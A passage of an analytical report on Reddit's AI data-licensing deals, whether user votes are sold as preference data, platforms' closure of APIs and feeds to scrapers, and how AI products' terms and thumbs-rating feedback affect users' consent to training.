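Reddit had 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter it earned $6.50 per daily user from advertising and 37 cents from "other" revenue, of which perhaps 23 to 34 cents was licensing. Google's $60 million comes to 46 cents per daily user over a full year. The original $203.0 million works out to about 1.2 cents for each of the 17 billion posts and comments in the archive. That amount covers several buyers over two or three years and includes all the new material.

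These figures are averages over a package whose contents are unknown, so none of them is the price of a vote. A large part of what Google and OpenAI bought may be up-to-date material for answering questions. The figures are little help in estimating what a particular reaction is worth, beyond its order of magnitude, which is small.

### The Google renewal

Reddit has been trying to get better terms for more than a year. In September 2025, executives told Bloomberg that Reddit was in early talks with Google about its next agreement. Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025) describes a proposal to integrate Reddit more deeply with Google's AI products and encourage Google's users to contribute actively on Reddit. Reddit was asking for new contributors as part of its compensation, which makes sense for a forum because its supply of new posts and votes depends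 on them.

Reddit's position looked strong in 2025. *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reported that the site's traffic had surged since the Google and OpenAI deals. By May 2026 some investors were hoping that a new Google licence would bring in $300 million to $500 million a year, five to eight times the current fee, because AI answers cite Reddit so often. *Reddit May Benefit From Google AI Search Changes, RBC Says* (MT Newswires, 2026) reports that the bank RBC doubted this, because paying Reddit that much would set an expensive precedent for Google and lead other sites to make similar demands. RBC put the renewal date at early 2027. This fits Reddit's accounts, which show only $24.8 million still to come in 2027 from the long-term contracts in force at the end of 2025, about two and a half months' worth at the 2026 rate.

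Quartz (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in July that Reddit's leaders were questioning whether the arrangement still served the company, since Google's AI answers were reducing visits to other sites. Reddit then announced no new licences with its second-quarter results, and its shares fell 21%, their worst drop ever. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) attributes the fall to the missing deals. I suspect this is only part of the reason, as Reddit also told investors on its results call that visits from search engines had become more volatile.

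Reddit published its third-quarter report on 29 October. According to Rijo, Reddit warned in its letter to shareholders that search traffic had fallen "meaningfully" and was still falling in October. If this continued, the number of daily users could drop by a low double-digit percentage before the end of the year. "Other" revenue still rose 35% from a year earlier, but Reddit doesn't explain in its accounts what drove the increase. As of early December 2026, neither company has announced a renewal.

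A rough calculation shows why Reddit might hesitate to renew at the old price. It earned about $2.9 billion from advertising in the four quarters to September 2026. More than 80% of what it earns from its audience comes from people who log in and use its app, according to Rijo, which leaves at most $585 million from everyone else. If AI answers kept away enough visitors to cost Reddit a tenth of that, the loss would be about as large as Google's annual fee. But refusing to renew might not bring the visitors back. Google said in 2024 that the licence did not change how it uses pages that anyone can crawl, so it could presumably go on summarising threads without one, unless Reddit shut out its crawler and gave up the remaining search traffic too. (Some publishers consider this kind of choice an antitrust matter.)

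Losing search visitors reduces voting less than it reduces advertising, at least at first, because Reddit only lets people with accounts vote, and most people who arrive from a search read a thread and leave. Voting would suffer later if fewer of these visitors stayed and became voters.

### Are votes part of what is sold?

Reddit's data buyers almost certainly receive scores. Google and OpenAI both get the Data API, and Reddit's ordinary API returns a score with each post and comment. It would be odd for Reddit to remove scores from its most expensive product when it shows them on its public pages.

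For posts, the API also returns the proportion of votes that were upvotes, and this lets a buyer estimate how many people voted each way. If S is the score and r is the proportion of upvotes, then

total votes = S / (2r − 1)

A post with a score of 400 and 90% upvotes has had about 400 / 0.8 = 500 votes, 450 up and 50 down. The estimate is poor when the upvote percentage is close to 50%, because Reddit rounds the percentage, and Reddit also slightly alters displayed scores to confuse spammers. More importantly, the API doesn't give the percentage for comments, which contain most of the answers. It is not known whether Google's version does.

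According to Google's announcement, the API will supply "enhanced signals" that help Google understand Reddit's content and display it, train on it and use it in other ways. These signals could plausibly include votes, topic labels, spam flags and records of what moderators have removed. Search Engine Journal, which covers the search industry, thought the phrase was about displaying content more usefully. Reddit's own announcement is vaguer and refers to "public posts, comments, etc."

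Reddit's prospectus also leaves unclear whether its data licences include votes. It praises voting at length as the way users pick out good content, and states that humans have reviewed anything that gains traction on the site. But the passages on data licensing refer to conversations, discussion and information, and don't mention votes. Reddit seems to regard voting as a feature that makes its text more valuable rather than as a separate product.

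There is no public evidence that any buyer gets Reddit's private record of who voted for what, and without it buyers can't correct the scores as Reddit could. Reddit's prospectus for investors describes voting as "completely anonymous" and states that this encourages people to take part. Selling the record, even with usernames replaced by codes, would put that promise at risk.

A buyer that has the scores need not use them as preference data. In 2019, OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose web pages for the training set of GPT-2, an early language model. It took pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3, using the score as a quick test of whether a page was worth reading. A developer can also use scores to decide which comment a chatbot should quote. Both uses are easier than training a reward model, and neither requires pairs of answers.

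No seller or buyer is known to have said that it uses licensed votes to train a reward model. Researchers have trained reward models on public votes, as with SHP, and a company with a licence could quickly do the same. But AI companies now have large stores of reactions to their own models' answers, which suit the purpose better. Google may well pay $60 million a year for a dataset containing billions of votes and make little use of them as preferences.

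### Stack Overflow and Yelp

Stack Overflow also announced deals with Google, in February 2024, and OpenAI, in May. It supplies both through a paid service called OverflowAPI. OpenAI agreed to credit Stack Overflow's community when ChatGPT draws on its answers. The prices are secret, and they can't be estimated from quarterly accounts because Stack Overflow belongs to the investment group Prosus and doesn't publish its own.

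Unlike in Reddit's case, much of the data in these two deals was already free. The public copies of Stack Exchange's databases include scores, mark accepted answers, and list individual upvotes and downvotes by post and date, though without the voter's name. A developer could build preference pairs from them without contacting Stack Overflow. The licence presumably adds fresher data, a more convenient format, technical help and a smaller chance of a lawsuit.

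The OpenAI announcement also comes closer to mentioning reactions than anything from Reddit does. It describes improving OpenAI's models with content and feedback from the Stack Overflow community. "Feedback" might equally mean votes or programmers' opinions of ChatGPT's answers, and neither company has explained which.

Yelp, a review site for restaurants and other businesses, is a clearer example of a platform selling ratings. Its paid API returns each business's average star rating and number of reviews. People use the stars to rate a business, not a piece of writing, so the ratings can help a chatbot recommend a restaurant but can't show it which of two answers is better written. Readers do judge the writing when they mark a review as useful, funny or cool, and Yelp includes the counts of those votes in a dataset it gives away for academic research.

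### What users and moderators are paid

Users grant Reddit broad rights in their posts when they accept its terms, and Reddit doesn't owe them a share of the licence fees. Some users were unhappy to learn what the posts were worth. 404 Media, a technology news site, wrote that the prospectus confirmed many people's fears that the previous year's changes were about controlling the site and making money from user data.

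The prospectus describes some ways for users to earn money, but none of them pays people for voting. Reddit's Contributor Program lets users reward one another for good posts with real money. Reddit also set aside about 1% of its common stock to fund community programmes, and it invited some users and moderators to buy shares at the initial price of $34. By May 2026 a share cost about $154, according to MT Newswires, so anyone who had bought at the initial price and held on had more than quadrupled their money. This was a return on savings they had put at risk, and users with no money to invest got none of it, however long they had been voting.

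If Reddit had split all of the $118.9 million it expected from long-term contracts in 2026 equally among its daily users, each would have received about 91 cents for the year. Paying by contribution would give prolific authors more, but it would require estimating how much each post or vote had improved a model, and buyers don't share the information needed to do that.

Moderators have a stronger claim. They are volunteers, they are far fewer than users, and their work directly affects the quality of the data. They remove spam and enforce rules such as the history forum's demand for sources, which shapes what a high score means in each community. In 2023 many of them closed their forums for days to protest Reddit's plan to charge for its API, which shows that they can at least threaten the supply of data. Reddit went ahead with the charges, and the moderators are still unpaid.

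## How platforms close off access to votes and posts

A data licence is worth little if anyone can collect the same data for free. Since 2023, Reddit, X and Stack Exchange have all restricted the free access that researchers, app makers and AI developers had used for years, mostly to collect posts and public scores. Reddit and Stack Exchange already kept individual users' votes largely private, so the dispute over voting data on those sites is about vote totals.

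Platforms use six kinds of gate, and each leaves something open.

| Gate | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| API keys and prices | Software that hasn't registered or paid | Web pages that anyone can read |
| Rate limits | Fast copying of a whole site | Small samples, and regular updates of a short list |
| Training bans in API terms | Nothing technically, but training on the data breaks a contract | Other uses, and data collected without the API |
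| robots.txt | Crawlers that choose to obey it | Crawlers that don't, and human readers |
| Login walls | Anyone without an account | Scrapers that open accounts, until the site bans them |
| Ending bulk downloads | Complete copies in one step | Old copies, and slow collection page by page |

The fourth gate, robots.txt, is a text file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers (programs that visit pages automatically) may fetch. The file can't stop a crawler that ignores it, which is one reason Reddit has also gone to court over scraping.

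### Reddit's API charges

Reddit opened its API in 2008 and let outside software use it for free for fifteen years. In April 2023, it announced that it would start charging for access. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that Reddit didn't need to give the value of its data to some of the world's largest companies for free. Fortune (2023) reported that he promised to keep access free for researchers and developers of moderation tools. The new API terms also gave no right to train AI models on users' content without the rights holders' permission.

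The charges hit apps for reading Reddit hardest. Reddit quoted a price of $12,000 per 50 million requests to Christian Selig, who made the popular reader Apollo. He estimated his bill at $20 million a year and closed the app. Huffman said that about 90% of outside apps could still use the data for free (Michigan Public, 2023), but the apps that had to pay had the most users.

The same price would have been trivial for an AI developer. A single request can return up to 100 comments with their scores, so reading each of the 17 billion posts and comments in Reddit's archive once would take 170 million requests and cost about $41,000 at Apollo's price. A reading app has to make new requests whenever someone opens a thread, while a developer building a training set needs to fetch each comment only once or twice. If Reddit's aim was to make AI companies pay, the restriction on training mattered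 far more than the price.

Free users faced a rate limit instead. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an assessment by a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, gives the limit as 100 requests a minute, or 144,000 a day. Copying the archive at that speed would take more than three years, though the limit is high enough to follow a few forums. NetLab also found that the API's search function returned only some of the matching posts. When the group searched for "brexit" sorted by relevance and then by date, the two searches returned different totals with only a small overlap. The API did return all the main information shown on Reddit's pages.

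Moderators led the protest, closing nearly 9,000 communities in June 2023, including some with tens of millions of subscribers. More than 4,000 were still closed at the end of the week, according to Fortune (2023). Many moderators did their unpaid work through outside apps. Those of r/Blind, a forum for blind and visually impaired people, said they could no longer moderate on a phone without them. Reddit exempted non-commercial accessibility apps but kept the charges. It also threatened to replace moderators who kept their communities closed, and later replaced some of them.

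### The loss of Pushshift

Researchers lost their main source of Reddit data before the charges began. Pushshift, an independent archive, had been copying Reddit's posts and comments since 2015 and had added those from earlier years. By April 2019 it held 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments, which anyone could search or download in monthly files. Reddit cut off Pushshift's API access in May 2023, saying the archive had broken the API rules. Reddit later restored the service, but only for approved moderators.

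Pushshift solved the problem that NetLab ran into by supplying a complete list of posts, which researchers need to find every post on a subject or take a fair sample of a forum. Reddit's own search doesn't provide one. Pushshift's scores were less dependable, because it often copied a comment soon after it appeared, before most of the votes came in. Careful users took the list of comments from Pushshift and then got their current scores from Reddit's API.

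Reddit promised researchers free access, but this was only partly useful. In an August 2024 letter to Huffman, Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, acknowledged the promise and that the API changes had targeted large AI companies, but wrote that the changes had still affected many research tools, projects and archives. She was somewhat hopeful about Reddit's new partnership with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to study data without handing over copies, but remained concerned about independent access.

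### A robots.txt for Google

In May 2024 Reddit published a Public Content Policy that allows only partners it trusts to collect data in bulk, even for non-commercial purposes. Data Phoenix, a newsletter on AI and data, reports that Reddit said it introduced the policy because companies were collecting public posts in bulk without permission or by misusing the permission they had.

Reddit changed its robots.txt file at the start of July. The public version barred all crawlers from the whole site, but Reddit served Google's crawler a different version that allowed access. Later that month, 404 Media found that Bing, DuckDuckGo and other search engines had stopped showing new Reddit posts. Reddit said the change was unrelated to its Google licence, and that some search companies would not make enforceable promises about how they used its content, including for AI. Even if that is accurate,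 Google was the only large search engine that could still list new threads, and the only one known to have a licence.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine, kept its access to Reddit until August 2025. Reddit then limited it to the homepage because AI companies had been taking posts from the saved copies. Reddit also objected that the archive preserved posts after users had deleted them. The saved pages showed scores on particular dates, which gave outsiders one of the few ways to check how a thread had looked in the past.

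Reddit restricted access to its API again in late 2025. Developers had been able to create their own keys, but now Reddit had to approve every application, according to Postpone, which makes software for scheduling Reddit posts. Postpone lost some features as a result.

### The end of RSS and the public API

In August 2026 Reddit told developers of outside apps to move to its Developer Platform, also called Devvit, where apps run inside Reddit's own system. At that point it still planned to "continue to support limited public API access". On 30 September it announced an end date instead. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, sets out the timetable:

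- **31 October 2026:** Reddit stops accepting new requests for API access.
- **13 November 2026:** RSS feeds end.
- **12 January 2027:** Reddit starts cutting off apps and users that haven't registered or responded to it.
- **March 2027:** public API access ends for everyone else.

Only partners with written agreements are exempt. Feedly may be one of them. The news reader gets Reddit posts through the API and expects to keep doing so, according to a developer quoted in *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026).

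RSS is a standard format in which a website lists its newest posts for other software to read. Reddit said it dropped its RSS feeds because scrapers were using them on a large scale. The feeds gave the text and address of each post but not its score, so closing them doesn't directly cut off access to votes. However, scrapers will have a harder time finding new posts, whose pages show the scores. Moderators can get alerts through an app for the chat services Discord or Slack. For other readers, Reddit said, "there is no replacement".

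The API matters much more for votes, because it does supply scores. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to move to the Developer Platform by the end of September. Reddit is offering $1,000 to each eligible app that completes the move, from a $1 million fund that is enough for about one in fourteen of those registered. The platform may suit a bot that removes spam, but it is a poor substitute for the API if a researcher wants to download a million comments and their scores for analysis, since Reddit decides what an app on its platform may do.

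Reddit has kept to the schedule so far. The Iconfactory (2026), which makes the feed-reading app Tapestry, warned its users in mid-October that Reddit had closed other ways of generating feeds as well as RSS. Downes (2026) wrote in *Reddit Blamed Scrapers for Killing RSS* on 13 November that the feeds were shutting down that day. As of early December, Reddit has not announced a reversal, and registered apps still have API access.

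### Reading without an account

On 29 October 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit would become "a primarily logged-in experience". Visitors had been able to read almost all of the site without an account for two decades, and nearly 59% of daily visitors in the third quarter were logged out, according to *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026).

Reddit will first test the change in countries outside the US, which it has not named. The homepage will stay open, and people who follow a link from a search engine or a friend will still see the linked post (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). Reddit is still deciding what else to show. A scraper that can pass for a visitor from a search engine could therefore still reach a thread, and presumably its score, so the barrier's strength will depend on how well Reddit can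 tell scrapers from real visitors.

Huffman gave four reasons in his post: a better experience for users, a stronger advertising business, safety regulation and the protection of Reddit's data. He wrote that "the vast majority" of unauthorised access to this data happens through logged-out pages, though Rijo (2026) points out in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* that he gave no figure. The claim is plausible, because scrapers have little reason to log in while the pages are open. But it doesn't show how much scraping a login wall would stop, because some scrapers would open accounts. Reddit could then limit or ban those accounts and hold their owners to its terms.

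Logging in also gives Reddit better preference data. People already needed an account to vote, but when they read while logged in, Reddit can link what they opened and ignored to their votes over months or years. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told Fischer that logged-in users are about five times as engaged as others. If the change persuades more readers to sign in, Reddit will collect more reactions while outsiders see fewer of them.

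### The platforms' reasons and the replies

Server load is the easiest of Reddit's reasons to check against its actions. In 2023 Reddit's staff reportedly told an app developer that the charges were needed to cover server costs and "the opportunity costs of users not using the official app". A price or a rate limit can address server costs, but only closing the apps or charging them heavily addresses the opportunity costs. Jeff Johnson, a developer whom Tsai quotes, similarly argues that Reddit already limited how often software could fetch its RSS feeds, so it could have set stricter limits instead of closing the feeds. Open RSS's *Go easy on the feeds, Reddit* compares the closure to shutting off a whole house's water because of a leaky faucet.

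This reply is weak because a large scraper can spread its requests over thousands of internet addresses, each of which stays under the limit. Stricter limits might drive out ordinary readers before they stopped the scraper. Requiring a free key for each feed would probably have been a better compromise, since Reddit could have cancelled the keys of people who abused them.

The need to remove deleted posts is a better reason to control access. Someone who deletes an embarrassing post can't make an unknown scraper delete its copy, but Reddit can require a licensee to do so. Huffman also argues that commercial deals let Reddit decide what buyers may use the data for. These are reasons to put conditions on access, but researchers could accept the same conditions without paying. The reasons are also weaker for scores, because a total of 40 votes doesn't reveal who cast them, and a researcher could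 store it with the post's ID and none of its text.

Downes thinks advertising is the real motive for closing the feeds, because logged-in readers, who already bring in most of Reddit's revenue, see better-targeted advertisements. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, believes only two of the three reasons Huffman gave Fischer, and thinks Reddit is closing because it isn't making enough money for its shareholders. Huffman had named advertising as a reason for the login change, so the critics are right about the motive, but Reddit wasn't hiding it. Closing helps Reddit protect its licence fees and sell advertisements, and it would have reason to close even if nobody were scraping the site.

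One moderator complained to Reddit that RSS was their only way of learning about new posts in some forums, according to Constantin. If moderators miss rule-breaking posts because they have lost their tools, the scores on those forums will become a worse guide to quality for everyone, including Reddit's paying customers.

### X and Stack Exchange

X, then called Twitter, raised its prices before Reddit did. Until early 2023, academics could collect up to 10 million posts a month for free. The new price for large-scale access started at $42,000 a month, or about $500,000 a year, which is more than many research grants. Lofgren's letter cites the monthly figure as an example of platforms pricing researchers out. The posts came with counts of likes and reposts, so researchers lost access to those counts too.

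In June 2024 X also stopped showing users which posts other people had liked, though people can still see who liked their own posts. Reddit had never generally made the equivalent lists of votes public. X said it wanted to let people like controversial posts without embarrassment. The change also stopped outsiders from studying individual likes, while X kept the full record.

A year later, X changed its developer terms to forbid using its API or content to train or fine-tune foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models). By then X belonged to xAI, which trains its chatbot, Grok, partly on X's posts. Reddit's training ban protects data that it sells to several developers, but X's ban also keeps data from xAI's competitors.

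Stack Exchange left much more open. For years it posted copies of its databases on the Internet Archive every three months. In July 2024 it moved the downloads to its own sites, where users have to log in, download each site's file separately and confirm that the data is not for training a large language model. The company wanted AI developers who profited from the data to pay for it. Many contributors objected that they had published their posts under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms.

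The new files still contain the scores and individual votes, without ordinary voters' names. Volunteers have continued to upload copies to the Internet Archive. The 2024 change is therefore a small obstacle in practice and mainly affects organisations that are careful to follow the terms they accept.

### Restrictions across the web

The largest study of such restrictions, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), covers web pages in general. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three widely used training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They tracked changes in each site's rules using archived copies of its robots.txt file and terms of service. Between 2023 and 2024, new robots.txt restrictions put at least 5% of all the text in C4 off limits, including at least 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service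 restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

The gap between 5% and 45% means that many sites prohibited crawling in their terms of service but not in robots.txt, the file that crawlers check. The study measured sites' stated restrictions, so it doesn't show how much text developers stopped collecting. It also didn't count votes, but a crawler that avoids a forum collects neither the posts nor their scores.

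Later figures show a similar trend, at least for news. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025. Only 9% of the misinformation sites in the study blocked one. The 60% figure can't be applied to sites where people vote, because news sites aren't forums and many sell subscriptions.

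### Vote datasets that can't be rebuilt

Most old datasets survive as copies, but several can no longer be updated or checked against their source. An early example is ELI5, a collection of questions, answers and scores from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" that researchers built from Pushshift's files in 2019. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, withdrew the standard version after the 2023 changes because the source files were no longer available.

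SHP, the Stanford dataset of Reddit preferences, is still available to download. Its 385,000 pairs involve at most 770,000 comments, so a developer with free API access could update all the scores in 7,700 requests, or about 77 minutes. Since 31 October newcomers can't apply for that access, and from March 2027 nobody will have it without a written agreement. Developers won't be able to build a new SHP from recent threads on the same terms, although Google and OpenAI, which have licences, could presumably do it in a few days. The dataset that Askell and colleagues built from Reddit votes was never public, so outsiders couldn't have updated it.

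Preference datasets based on Stack Exchange are easier to update. Hugging Face researchers published one in 2023 with more than 10 million questions, using the scoring formula of Askell and colleagues. Anyone can still download the data needed for a newer version, but they must promise not to use it to train a language model.

Records of individual votes were always rare. In 2010 Reddit published a file of votes that users had agreed to donate for research, but its public API provided no way to extend the file. On X, outsiders can no longer collect new lists of which users liked which posts.

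Volunteers have continued Pushshift's work since 2023 by gathering new Reddit posts and comments through the API. The March closure will stop them unless Reddit makes an exception. If Reddit reopened the API years later, they could recover the final scores of most comments they had missed, but not comments deleted in the meantime or how each score had changed as votes came in.

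## How terms of service produce consent

Reddit can sell access to its users' posts because users gave it permission when they signed up. Like most platforms, it relies on a user agreement, which is a contract, and a privacy policy, which describes the personal data it collects and how it uses them. The contract mainly covers posts, while votes appear mainly in the privacy policy, so users have given much vaguer permission for their votes.

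### A licence for posts, a notice for votes

People who post on Reddit keep their copyright but grant Reddit a licence. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the terms in February 2024, as Reddit was notifying users of a revised agreement and a large AI deal was being reported. For users outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, the licence is worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable. Reddit can also transfer or sublicense it, which lets Reddit pass posts on to a company such as Google. Later versions of the agreement list AI training as an example of a permitted use.

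Reddit's user agreement defines "content" as text, links, images, video and other materials, and doesn't mention votes. A lawyer could argue that a vote is a kind of information submitted through an account, but the licence covers rights to adapt, perform and display content, which don't fit votes well. Reddit's privacy policy does list voting among the actions it records, along with saving, hiding and reporting posts. Reddit therefore probably doesn't need the licence to use votes. It tells users that it collects them and uses them to run and improve its services, and users accept this by continuing to use the site.

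Users cannot revoke the licence they grant Reddit. Reddit requires data buyers to drop deleted posts, but that rule is in its own content policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024), and Reddit could presumably change it. When a user closes an account, its posts stay up without the username unless the user deletes them first. Users must withdraw votes one at a time, and they can't withdraw votes in threads that a community has archived.

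Huffman said in May 2024 that licensees also may not try to identify users, use the data to target advertisements or build a competitor to Reddit. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that he promised not to share private data, such as private messages, e-mail addresses and phone numbers. A user's upvote history is surely private data too, but it was not among his examples.

X similarly distinguishes posts from reactions. Since November 2024 its terms have given it a licence to train AI models on users' content, while its privacy policy lists likes as a kind of interaction. In 2024 X also introduced a setting that allowed training by default but let users opt out. The setting mentioned users' posts and their conversations with Grok, but not the likes they give to other people.

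LinkedIn takes a licence over "information and content", which is broad enough to include a reaction. The licence ends when the user deletes the material or closes the account, except where other people have copied it or LinkedIn has already sublicensed it. Users can refuse AI training in their settings, but refusing doesn't affect training LinkedIn has already done.

Contributors to Stack Overflow license their posts under Creative Commons and also grant the company a separate, irrevocable licence, which continues even after a post is removed. The site locks votes after a few minutes, and voters can't withdraw them after that unless someone edits the post.

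### Defaults in AI products

Chatbots and coding tools send the user's words and reactions straight to the company that trains the model, so their terms cover training much more openly. The table shows the rules for personal accounts in late 2026. OpenAI's rules are in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Google's are in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and Anthropic's are in *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*.

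| Product | Training on chats by default | How to refuse | How long the company keeps data | Business customers | Does a thumbs click override a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes the chat, then usually up to 30 days | Excluded unless they opt in | Yes, for the whole conversation |
| Claude | Users must choose; the switch was already on in the 2025 pop-up | Privacy settings | Up to 5 years, or 30 days after a refusal | Excluded, unless someone sends feedback | Yes, for the whole conversation |
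| Gemini | Yes | Turn off "Keep activity" | 18 months by default, up to 3 years for chats seen by reviewers, or 72 hours after a refusal | Separate terms may apply | Yes, including the last 24 hours of chats |
| Meta AI | Yes | Object, in Europe and Brazil | As long as Meta considers necessary; users can delete chats | Meta may also use people's chats with businesses that use its AI | Most users have no refusal to override |
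| GitHub Copilot | Yes, since 24 April 2026 | Privacy settings | No period announced | Excluded | No exception announced |

Meta's users have the least choice. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) found that Meta let people opt out of training only in Brazil and Europe. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's privacy policy now covers prompts, responses and feedback given to Meta's AI, and lets Meta use people's activity across its products to develop that AI. This wording is broad enough to include a like on a friend's photo, but it isn't evidence that Meta trains on such likes. Messages to friends have somewhat more protection. In a November 2025 clarification to *Privacy Matters* (2023), Meta said it may train on messages that people choose to share with its AI features.

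Users who refuse lose more with some products than with others. ChatGPT users who refuse keep their chat history, and GitHub promises that Copilot users who do so will keep all the AI features. Gemini users who turn off Keep activity lose the connection to some services, including Google Workspace, and can't give the assistant tasks to complete in a remote browser. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* described an unusually blunt on-screen notice about human reviewers and warned readers that switching the setting off had a downside.

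A single opt-out setting doesn't always cover all of a user's data. ChatGPT has separate controls for voice data and for extra context from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI may train on what a personal user writes in sessions under Daybreak Blue, a programme for sensitive work, even if the user has opted out. Google can turn Gemini chats into anonymised data for improving its services, whatever the user's settings.

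### What a thumbs-down gives away

Someone who has opted out of training can still allow it for a whole conversation by rating one answer, according to OpenAI's help pages. Anthropic will also train on material that users give feedback about, "even if you opt out", according to a clause in its consumer terms quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Google collects more: if someone with Keep activity off sends feedback, it takes the last 24 hours of their chats, along with any uploads and data from connected apps. Someone who complains about a recipe may therefore also send Google a medical question they asked Gemini earlier that day.

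The companies have a practical reason to collect more than the rating, because a thumbs-down is useless for training unless the developer knows which answer it refers to and what the user asked. But that doesn't explain why a user can't send a complaint for staff to read while refusing to let a model train on the chat. A second button, or a tick box beside the rating, would let users do both.

Anthropic reduces the problem by showing the user a feedback form after the click, which at least gives them a moment to reconsider, and by not combining the feedback with their other conversations. It also unlinks the feedback from the user's ID before using it, though this won't help much if the user typed their name and diagnosis into the chat.

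GitHub doesn't train on Copilot interaction data from people who have opted out, and it seems to treat ratings as part of that data. Unless its terms make an exception elsewhere, a programmer's opt-out still applies when they rate a suggestion.

At work, the person who rates a chat may not be entitled to decide how it is used. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats by default, but a thumbs click lets it use the chat, according to the commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?* An employee could therefore release a conversation full of company plans by giving one bad answer a thumbs down. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by switching ratings off for everyone. OpenAI leaves more of the decision to the customer. It says organisations that use its API can choose to share feedback and can manage that choice for each project or for the whole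 organisation.

Companies say less about implicit feedback. GitHub lists suggestions that users accept or modify, and Google lists logs of people's interactions with Gemini. On their help pages about training, OpenAI and Anthropic mention content, conversations and thumbs ratings, but not copying an answer or asking for a new one. Even a careful reader would not know whether opting out of training covers those actions.

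### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only in limited cases, such as when users sent feedback or had agreed to it. On 28 August 2025, it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would ask all users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. New users would choose at sign-up, and existing users would choose in a pop-up window.

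The sources give different dates for the change. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, gives existing users until 28 September to choose. Anthropic then moved the date to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) gives 25 September, probably by mistake. Anyone who accepted early came under the new terms immediately.

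aggregoctt's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* describes a pop-up with a large black "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller line about training next to a switch that was already on. Users could turn the switch off before accepting, and after the deadline they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. Anthropic called this giving users a choice, while Wheeler calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler's description is closer, because someone who clicked "Accept" without reading had agreed to training.

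Anthropic was more careful with older data. The new terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed. This excluded most of what people had written under the earlier promise, but someone who reopened a long conversation from months before to ask one more question may not have realised that this made all of it available for training. Anthropic can keep chats in its training pipelines for up to five years in a form that no longer identifies the user. If the user later switches training off, Anthropic won't use their earlier chats in future training, but it won't remove them from training already under way or from finished models.

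### GitHub's change of 2026

GitHub announced its change for Copilot on 25 March 2026, giving users 30 days to object before it took effect. GitHub had previously said that it did not use data from any plan for training, according to a programmer's account, Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026). Users who had already refused to let GitHub collect their data for product improvement kept that setting. heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports that students and teachers with free Pro accounts were also exempt.

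GitHub's legal wording resembles Reddit's. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) describes a new section under which users who don't opt out license their inputs and outputs to GitHub and its affiliates for training AI models. Its examples of inputs and outputs are prompts, code and suggestions. These don't include thumbs ratings, so for ratings GitHub probably relies on its privacy statement, where it added AI development as a purpose for using personal data. In Europe and the UK, GitHub calls this purpose a legitimate interest, a legal ground that doesn't require consent.

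GitHub says it won't train on private repositories (stored code that only chosen people can see) "at rest". This doesn't cover code that Copilot reads while a programmer is working in a private repository, which can become training data unless the programmer has opted out. After an opt-out, GitHub stops collecting from that point onwards. Anthropic's promise is stronger because it also covers future use of chats it already has.

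A large customer can respond by restricting which licences its staff use, as Washington State University does in its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*. The university approves Copilot for its own code only under business or enterprise licences that it manages. Staff may use a personal plan on that code only if they have turned training off and obtained written approval in advance. An individual programmer can also turn training off, but has to buy a different product to get terms that exclude training from the start.

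### Quiet changes and the Federal Trade Commission

Most users learn of new terms from an e-mail or a notice inside the product, if at all. Anthropic used both. Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* reports that Meta promised to notify users in its products and by e-mail several weeks before its 2025 change took effect. In September 2024, however, 404 Media found that LinkedIn had begun training AI on users' data before it updated its terms.

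Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had warned in February 2024 that it could be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. They cited two earlier cases. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, for renting out customers' details after promising not to and then rewriting its policy. In 2023 it acted against 1Health.io, a genetic testing company that widened its policy on data sharing and applied the change to people who had already sent in their DNA.

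A company that openly announces a change and applies it only to new data does neither of the things the FTC staff warned about, even if training is on by default and most people never change the setting. Anthropic and GitHub both gave public notice and let users opt out. The warning would apply more naturally to a forum that made a small edit to its privacy policy and then used ten-year-old votes for a new purpose.

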